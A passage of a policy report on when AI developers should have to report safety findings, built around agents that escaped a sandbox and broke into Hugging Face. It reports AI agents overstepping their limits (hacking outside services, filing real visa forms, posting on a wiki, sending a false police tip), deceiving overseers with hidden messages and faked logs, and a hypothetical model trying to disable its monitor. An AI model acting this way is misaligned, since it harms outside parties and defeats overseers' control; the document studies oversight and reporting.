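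### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks and ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The models, working as many separate agents, got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

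The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from OpenAI's first statement (2026), issued on 21 July and later updated, and from OpenAI's longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds what the two companies asked each other, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

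| Date | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run reaches the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices such access, and messages between agents, in late May |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service | OpenAI's security staff, who repair the service but do not see what the messages mean; testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the attack and tells law enforcement |
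| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | The public; OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learns that the attacker had used them | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
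| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the models had also got into four accounts at other services | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI says that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May | The public |

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI realized it was responsible only after contacting Hugging Face. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, citing Reuters, reports that by then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it.

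OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, though it could hardly have kept its part secret for long once Hugging Face knew about the credentials. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### What a team had seen in May

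The late-May observation matters most for a duty to volunteer, because it came about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and accepts that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response.

Under a recognition standard like the nuclear rule's, OpenAI had nothing to report until July, because nobody responsible had understood what the team's observation meant. The duty could have begun in May under a reasonable support standard, since staff had seen models reach the internet after the company had cut off the models' access. If the consumer product timetable had applied and the team had made its observation on Friday 29 May, the news would have had to reach a responsible executive by 5 June, and a report would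 have been due by about 23 June, two and a half weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face.

It is hard to know what officials would have done with such a report. Developers often see models cheat or act outside their tasks, and a report of one more case might have gone unread, like many of the trial reports at the FDA's cancer office. The duty might have done more good inside OpenAI, because deciding whether to report would have required someone to take the team's observation to people who could stop the tests. VEPCO's engineer in the 1970s and Goldman Sachs's staff in 2009 also had information that never reached the people who needed it.

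In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which fits the alert of 19 July. It did not mention that another team had seen related behaviour in May. A regulator could call this a misleading half-truth. But OpenAI described its findings as preliminary, and the people who wrote the statement may not have known about the May observation. If they didn't, California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect the company.

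### Did California's law apply?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Three of the four kinds are fairly easy to rule out. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Harm from a catastrophic risk is harder to rule out, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is part of the statutory definition. But the definition also requires a risk of disaster on the scale the statute sets, and a search for test answers was far from that.

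That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was "arguably" not required to report, but that some of the conditions might be met. More evidence came out in August.

| Condition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents left each other hidden messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
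| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, and the first escapes happened in training | OpenAI had told the models to look for complex attack paths |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control | The damage was limited, and almost any gain in ability raises the risk somewhat |

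The detail about the logs comes from Mission Local's description of a report by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published on 26 August, after Snow gave his opinion. The report strengthens the case that the first condition was met, and OpenAI's own account strengthens the case for the second. The case for the third is still the weakest, as Arnold and Llerena expected, and a company could reasonably have decided that this condition was not met. No court has considered the question, and the same uncertainty will arise in New York and Illinois.

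Some press coverage made the law look narrower than it is. KQED reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also covers the fourth kind of incident, and its exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener did not argue that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which he still considers a strong law. SB 53 was narrowed partly to get it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that amendments to address opponents' concerns had limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". If loss of control had counted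 without an injury, OpenAI would have found it much harder to stay outside the definition.

Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the definition as well as its scope. A developer owes the state a report only if it decides that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, but officials would need a report to judge either question. If the developer decides not to report, officials have nothing to check its reasoning against. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise concludes that California will need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

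Other laws may have applied. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, so one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not purely experimental. In its August account, OpenAI did not mention reporting to the EU's AI Office, though it may have done so in confidence.

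Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter of 3 August that it might have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked it to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about when it became aware of the intrusion and about any earlier intrusions. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation. All of these attorneys general had learned of the incident from public announcements.

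### The incidents that came out later

An executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that OpenAI's agents had also broken into one of its customers' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed at the time. None of these incidents triggered a report under SB 53 either, according to Mission Local.

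The burst of disclosures fits Dye's model of silence. Before July, outsiders had little reason to suspect that a developer who said nothing about escapes was hiding one. Once they knew that escapes happened, silence became more suspicious, and companies with something to disclose had more to gain from disclosing it. The companies may also have gone back through their records and found incidents they had missed. In either case, the disclosures began only after a victim had spoken, and the German case stayed hidden for another six weeks.

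The public still cannot always tell why a company has disclosed no incidents. When KQED published its article in July, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had revealed no comparable events. They may have had none, not noticed them or kept quiet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Companies' reports to the OES are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

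OpenAI brought in outside investigators but set the terms of their work. METR and Redwood's 91-page report covers how the agents behaved over a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes late May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. The report therefore does not address what OpenAI knew and when, which would determine whether the company had broken a duty to volunteer safety information.

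### A discovery the companies took to the government

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

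Three days earlier, on 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had publicly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief (2026). They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm the reaction.

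The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, without giving a separate reason for each. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were strengthening safeguards so their models would not help anyone develop such attacks. Publishing the methods would have undone these precautions, because most organisations have not yet moved to the newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving in the first half of 2027.

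Secrecy about the dates is harder to justify on those grounds. Without the dates, outsiders can't check whether the companies reported "promptly". A company that studied a finding for three months before reporting it could also say it reported promptly, though three months would exceed the chemical law's 30-day deadline. The government presumably knows when it received the reports, but it has to rely on the companies' own accounts of when they made the discoveries.

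No AI law seems to have required the notice. The finding was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody had been hurt and no model had deceived its developer. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use might eventually have covered it, but they go to California's emergency office, which is poorly placed to address a flaw in national cryptography. The EU Code's duty to update a safety report applies to models on the market, and these were unreleased. The federal voluntary framework may contain a promise to report such findings, but its terms are not public.

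The companies deserve credit for going to the agency best placed to act. But the case is weak evidence that they would volunteer other findings, because they had unusually little to lose by reporting this one. Other people had designed the flawed mathematics, and finding the flaw showed how capable the companies' models were. Both companies also rely on the affected kind of protection. By contrast, admitting in May that models had escaped their sandbox would have exposed a failure of OpenAI's own controls. The cryptography notice still carried some risk. Officials had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and evidence of a new dangerous ability could have prompted them to do so again.

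### What published safety reports left out

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models. In October 2026, METR reviewed one of them in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out the danger.

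METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that were missing from the public version. There may be a good reason to withhold such examples, since a list of what the monitors miss would help people evade them. But a reader of the public version would still get too favourable a view of the monitoring, much as an investor would from a half-truth.

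SB 53 does not settle how far a developer can go in this direction. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets developers redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so the Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation. If Anthropic's report falls under these rules, its redactions may be lawful. The public would not have learned that they mattered if Anthropic had not let METR see the redacted material or if METR had not published its doubts.

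In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, based only on public documents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to rating each new model from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

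OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control, which had just occurred at Hugging Face.

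This is a dispute about scheduled publication, so nobody has to prove what OpenAI knew or when. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework and, when it releases a model, to summarise the assessments it made under that framework. OpenAI either assigned the ratings privately and should have summarised them, or never assigned them and so did not follow its framework. Its best defence is that the older assessments count as the ones it promised in the framework, which is plausible for cyberattacks and much less so for loss of control.

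## Which new findings should an AI developer have to report unprompted?

California's law did not require developers to report the escapes and break-ins of 2026 or, probably, the cryptography discoveries. Lawmakers who want officials to learn of such things have to set new conditions for reporting, and the record of nuclear, financial and drug regulation suggests five tests for choosing them.

### Five tests for a trigger

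A reporting requirement is worth having only if the finding could change what an official does. None of the three American states with frontier laws licenses models, so officials there usually decide only whether to warn possible targets, tell a better-placed agency or open an investigation. As at North Anna, it is enough that a reasonable official would want to study the finding, even if it later proves harmless.

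A duty to volunteer information also achieves the most when only the developer has it. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed what its staff saw in May. Some dangers never involve a large developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The paper calls for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents.

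How quickly news loses its value matters mostly for setting the reporting deadline. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

Staff also have to be able to recognise a finding that must be reported. An engineer can check a test result against a sentence in a filed report much more easily than she can decide whether "catastrophic risk" has "materially increased". She also needs someone to report it to. In September, OpenAI began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

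Finally, officials must be able to read the reports they receive. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, or about 12 a year. Ten developers reporting at that rate would send 120 a year, compared with the 17,686 that reached the FDA's cancer office. But a legal duty could bring in more, because OpenAI chose its six without any threat of a fine, and fear of liability increased the number of drug reports. Even with ten times as many, officials would receive about five reports each working day, which a small team could read.

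### A capability beyond what the developer last reported

The developer in the running example told its regulator in March that its model could not break into a defended network without human help, but in May the model broke into one on its own. The closest published case is the pair of cryptography discoveries announced in December, although outsiders can't tell whether they went beyond what the two companies had last told officials.

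According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about "capabilities of concern". The agreement also covers exploitable flaws and threats such as unauthorised access to models. It is unclear how much the companies use it.

Drug law has the closest rule, which requires companies to report worrying laboratory studies during trials. Its definition of "unexpected" would also work well for AI. If an ability counts as unexpected when it exceeds the developer's last report or forecast, a developer can reduce what it has to report by forecasting honestly. To stop developers from forecasting every imaginable ability, a regulator could copy the FDA and accept only dated forecasts of abilities the company actually suspects.

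The best argument for this trigger is that officials can prepare only for abilities they know about. Reporting is still urgent if the developer restricts access to the model, because two companies found cryptographic weaknesses independently, and a hostile government might find them too.

The case against requiring developers to report new capability findings is that capabilities improve all the time and test results depend on how hard the testers try. Polinsky and Shavell's objection, that a duty to disclose discourages testing, is also strongest here because many capability tests are optional.

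A threshold based on average scores would miss too much. If a model succeeds at a type of attack in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so a developer could easily and honestly report that the model cannot do it. An attacker can keep trying. One success that staff have checked should therefore be enough to require a report, provided it falls in a named dangerous field, such as cyberattacks, weapons or evading human control, and contradicts or goes beyond the last filed report. A 15-day deadline, as in drug trials, seems reasonable while only the company can use the model. Once customers can use it, New York's 72-hour deadline would be better.

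### A safeguard that failed or proved weaker than claimed

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the roughly two-month delay (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The tip was an incident, but the delay in detecting it is also evidence about a safeguard, because monitoring that missed a message to the police for that long may have missed other things. METR raised a similar doubt in October, when it judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

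Nuclear operators have eight hours to report a condition that could have disabled a safety function, even if nothing went wrong. This is because the plant's safety analysis assumes the function works. AI developers make the same kind of assumption when they call a model's risks acceptable because of a filter or a monitor.

New York's 2025 bill included failed controls among the things developers would have to report. But users get around filters every day, and reporting every case would overwhelm officials. A report describing an unfixed weakness could also help an attacker who got hold of it.

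Both problems shrink if the duty covers only safeguards that a filed report relies on, and if the threshold compares failure rates. If a filter reported to block 99% of dangerous requests actually blocks 95%, it lets through five times as many as reported, although the block rate is only four percentage points lower. The developer might have to report when the measured failure rate is at least double the stated one. Small tests would often trigger this rule by chance. If the stated and true failure rates are both 1%, a test of 100 requests will produce two or more failures about 26% of the time. With 1,000 requests, 20 or more failures would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the rule should set a minimum sample size, though this need not apply when a safeguard breaks down completely.

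A 72-hour reporting deadline would suit a weakness that has not yet been fixed. The developer would need to report which safeguard is affected, how far it falls short and the planned repair, but not the method of attack.

### An internal incident or near miss

Anthropic disclosed another incident in October. According to Hoefer, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A report after the May filings might have prevented the August ones, if anyone at the company had noticed by then.

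By contrast, researchers rather than OpenAI revealed that the company's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, pieced the story together from the site's edit history and published it on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

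Federal agencies now have a definition that would fit such events. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. It need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

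This definition is much better suited to early warning than California's, because it requires no injury and includes testing and internal use. But under it, actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A legal duty would have to cover these actions too, because a hijacked agent can do as much harm as one that misbehaves without an attacker's direction.

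The nuclear event lists are the closest mandatory precedent, since they also require reports of events that caused no harm. Aviation is the better model for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary safety reporting system to NASA. Aviation staff trust the system because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some protection from liability.

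Supporters of this trigger can point out that a single odd event often means little until somebody compares it with others, and only a central office can compare events across companies. Critics can reply that agents depart from their instructions constantly. Governor Hochul's complaint about the original New York bill was fair here. The word "significant" in the federal definition also leaves the hardest judgment to the company.

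A workable compromise would require notice within 72 hours if an agent acts without permission on a system outside the company, or disables or evades the company's own monitoring. The developer would report the number of other control incidents and near misses, by type, in its quarterly summary. The rule should apply equally to models that the company never sells, since such models were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

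### Evidence that undoes a filed test result

OpenAI has described a model it designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations "had not captured". They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. This was a sensible response, but any official who held a report based on the earlier evaluations would have been relying on tests that the company knew to be incomplete.

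Financial regulation has two close equivalents. In the United States, companies must announce when their earlier accounts are unreliable, and in Britain, firms must correct what they have told the FCA. American drug law is weaker, as the Zolgensma case showed.

Of the four classes, this one passes the five tests most easily. The official already has the report, and staff can compare the new evidence with a specific sentence in it. The developer usually knows about the error before anyone else, and serious corrections should be rare.

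The main objection to requiring corrections is that companies might respond by claiming less, as American securities law allows. A developer that expected to have to correct every confident sentence would write vague ones. The law would therefore have to specify what the original report must contain. Researchers also often find small errors in evaluations, and most don't affect the conclusion.

A developer could be required to report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a conclusion in a filed report no longer holds. A deadline of five working days from that point, rather than from the end of its reassessment, would often give it time to rerun a test and find that the conclusion still holds.

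The table applies the five tests to each class. The last column is guesswork, apart from the figure based on OpenAI's six reports.

| Finding | Could it change a decision? | Does only the developer know? | Does delay cost safety? | Can staff recognise it? | Reports a year from one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability beyond the last report | Yes, in a dangerous field | Usually | Most if customers can use the model | Yes, given a written forecast | A few |
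| Safeguard weaker than claimed | Yes, if the safety report relies on it | Often, though attackers may know | Yes, until the developer fixes it | Yes, if the developer measures failures | Perhaps ten |
| Incident or near miss | Sometimes only as part of a pattern | Until a victim notices | Yes, if outsiders or monitoring are affected | Often not at first | About 12 at OpenAI's present rate, far more with every near miss |
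| Evidence against a filed result | Yes | Almost always | Depends on who is relying on the result | Yes | One or two |

### What should stay out

Most research results fail at least one of these tests. A safety official has nothing to decide when a model gets better at mathematics, translation or ordinary programming, even if the improvement far exceeds the forecast. Progress in a dangerous field can wait for the next scheduled report if it stays within the forecast.

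The chemical rules suggest two more exclusions, one for results that only confirm a well-known effect and one for information the agency already has. An AI developer likewise shouldn't have to report another example of a familiar trick for getting past filters, or a weakness that outside researchers have already reported to the regulator.

Researchers often train or prompt a model to deceive them in order to study deception, and officials don't need a notice each time this works. A developer should have to report such a result only if it contradicts something in a filed report, such as a claim that the monitor would catch this sort of deception. California's exemption for tests that elicit deception has no such exception. Developers also should not have to report half-finished analyses, failed training runs or theories about why a model behaves as it does, because a duty that covered them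 would discourage people from writing things down.

### Who is proposing what

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

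By September the request had changed slightly. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for prompt written notice to *affected parties* when a model bypasses another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or data. The word "could" in the August version might have covered a failed attempt, but this version requires the attempt to succeed. He also backed federal reporting of other serious incidents, which OpenAI was still working to define.

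Either version would cover the attack on Hugging Face. Neither would clearly cover the visa applications or the false police tip, because the model apparently didn't have to defeat any security to send them. The same is probably true of the wiki posts. They also wouldn't cover a new capability, a weak safeguard or a flawed test unless it led to such a breach. OpenAI's proposal would be a real improvement on the present law, but it covers the part of the problem that victims are most likely to discover for themselves.

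*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks on whether they fixed the problem. According to the brief, OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, the summer's main case. Kara objects that Europe's rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

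*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Newsom, supplied the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. Under this approach, companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The report treated adverse event reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release. That focus suits drugs better than it suits models that escape during testing. Ziosi and her colleagues build on the same approach in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen both its capacity to evaluate models and the flow of information about serious incidents.

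These groups are less independent of each other than their agreement might suggest. Kevin Wei, who co-wrote the paper on reporting systems, also worked on the Carnegie report and is affiliated with GovAI.

In 2024, before the recent incidents, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers share safety information with trusted people in government and industry, first voluntarily and later under regulation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary from the policy institute IAPS, describes a bond-like scheme to make voluntary reporting work, in which developers would pay money in advance and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Under regulation, a safe harbour would protect developers from liability arising from their reports.

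Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, drugs and aviation. They found that few systems both teach the industry safety lessons and hold companies accountable, because fines deter the candour that learning requires. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. Companies could then report near misses to a body like NASA that cannot punish anyone, and send corrections to filed reports to the regulator that relies on those reports.

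They also distinguish an *incident*, which is an event that caused harm or could have, from an *issue*, which is a dangerous condition that has not yet produced such an event. A new hacking ability, a weak filter and a faulty evaluation are all issues. Most current proposals are therefore limited, because a law can expand its definition of an incident to cover every near miss and still miss these three of the four classes of finding.

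### The case against wider duties

The burden on officials worries even people who favour more reporting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate between the EU's approach of requiring reports only of serious harm and proposals to cover all incidents and near misses. Wider duties put a greater burden on both developers and officials, particularly if people have to review each report.

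The direct cost of reporting is easy to exaggerate. If a report took $20,000 of staff time between the developer and the regulator, it would pay for itself with a one-in-50,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster. But the FDA's experience suggests that reviewers can miss the one notice that matters among a thousand sent out of caution. Rewriting the drug rule in 2010 didn't reduce the number of notices, so a legislature has good reason to start with a narrow set of triggers and add more as it learns which ones help.

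If reporting rules start narrow, officials see little of what they are missing. Under California's list, even an attack on another company's servers produced no report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested criteria on real incidents, which it says no earlier work had done, and found that current frameworks systematically fail to detect some of them. A middle course is to put doubtful categories in the quarterly summary first, and give them a shorter deadline if the summaries prove useful.

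Vague definitions have already stalled one federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology compared the phrase "critical safety incident" with that law, which still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers. Key details were still uncertain in late September, according to Poireault (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most reporting provisions name a body to notify but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

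A residual duty is deliberately vague, so this objection applies to it more strongly than to a list. Civil penalties and an official to ask reduce the problem for firms under Britain's Principle 11, but they can't remove it. Small developers without specialist lawyers would suffer most from the uncertainty, which is one reason to apply the residual duty only to the largest developers, as SB 53 already does with its quarterly summaries.

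Reports could also leak, and a central file of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests, and SB 53 directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security risks before passing reports on. But the exemption doesn't protect the reports from hackers. Officials could ask for the method of attack only when they need it and view it on the developer's premises. A state emergency office is the wrong recipient for a finding like the cryptographic flaws, and the law should name a federal one.

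Companies also have reason to fear their own reports because, as Hoefer notes, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Kara and Kolt's group propose safe harbours to address this. A limited safe harbour might bar officials from using the report as evidence in a penalty case but let them prove the conduct in other ways. If it also excused the conduct, a company could gain immunity for anything by reporting it in time.

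Reporting to several governments at once is also a burden. Before SB 53 became law, OpenAI wrote to Newsom about letting compliance with international and federal frameworks satisfy state requirements (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Once New York's law takes effect in January, a developer would have to report an incident that met every definition to five offices: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. That is manageable while the American definitions match. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities, but calls the consensus imperfect. If each state added its own version of the four triggers here, a developer's lawyers could spend the first 72 hours comparing statutes. Shared wording and a single form would avoid most of this, as would a federal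 law that set a minimum and let states add to it only by using common definitions.

Other critics think a wider duty would achieve little without inspection. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement of SB 53 depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Under a wider duty enforced this way, an honest company would take on the burden of reporting while a dishonest one could stay silent at little risk. Kara's rules on preserving data would help, because investigators could later check who knew what.

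The federal government may settle some of these questions by other means. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump unveiled in October, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. But this demand probably doesn't create the specific duty that a prosecutor would need after *Safavian* unless a statute or regulation backs it.

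### Six findings in one year

Suppose the developer in the running example sells its model to the public. Besides its claim about break-ins, its March report stated that a filter had blocked 990 of 1,000 test requests for help with biological weapons, and that the model had never tried to switch off its monitor in 200 trials. The developer sends its regulator a summary every quarter. Over the rest of the year, staff make six discoveries.

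- On 12 May the model, with better tools, breaks into a test network by itself.
- In June the filter blocks only 950 of the same 1,000 requests after staff translate them into a less common language.
- In August an unreleased model, which only employees use, tries to copy a customer's file to an outside server. A firewall stops it.
- In September an engineer finds that the software scoring the monitor trials had counted 80 crashed runs as passes. A rerun of all 200 produces six attempts to switch the monitor off.
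- In October a researcher shows that anyone can reproduce the model's hacking skills in a small free model by training it on ordinary answers from the public version.
- In November a new version solves mathematics problems that the company had not expected it to solve for another year.

The table sorts findings under California's present law, under a list of the four triggers above, and under a residual duty to report safety information that a reasonable person would recognise as significant. The quarterly summary continues under all three, and under the list it also includes near misses.

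| Finding | California's present law | The four listed triggers | Residual duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, May | Next summary, if the developer assesses it as an internal-use risk | Report now, within 72 hours | Report now |
| Weaker filter, June | No report | Report now, within 72 hours | Report now |
| Blocked file copy, August | Next summary, on the same condition as the break-in | Next summary | Next summary, unless it forms part of a pattern |
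| Faulty scoring, September | Next summary, on the same condition as the break-in | Report now, within 5 working days | Report now |
| Copied skills, October | No report | No report | Report now |
| Mathematics, November | No report | No report | No report |

California's law produces no immediate report at all. The list produces three, and the residual duty four.

The last two columns differ on the October discovery. The result suggests that the company's control over who can use its model matters less than everyone had assumed, and a regulator would want to know that. Yet no model exceeded its forecast, no safeguard named in the March report failed, no agent misbehaved and no filed test was wrong. A legislature could add copying to the list afterwards, but the next unexpected finding would probably be of a different kind.

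The list works better for the May break-in. Under a residual duty alone, a manager could argue that the result wasn't significant because the test network was poorly defended or a rival's model could do the same. Under the list, the company would have to report the break-in anyway and could make those arguments in the report.

The August case shows how a residual duty can speed up a report that would otherwise wait. One blocked attempt is routine, but if the log showed a dozen in two weeks, each from a different project, a reasonable engineer would suspect a fault in the model. The duty would then apply, even though no single attempt met a listed trigger for immediate notice.

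The wording of the residual duty matters for October because, under a recognition standard like the nuclear rule's, the researcher's manager could delay the report by asking for another study.
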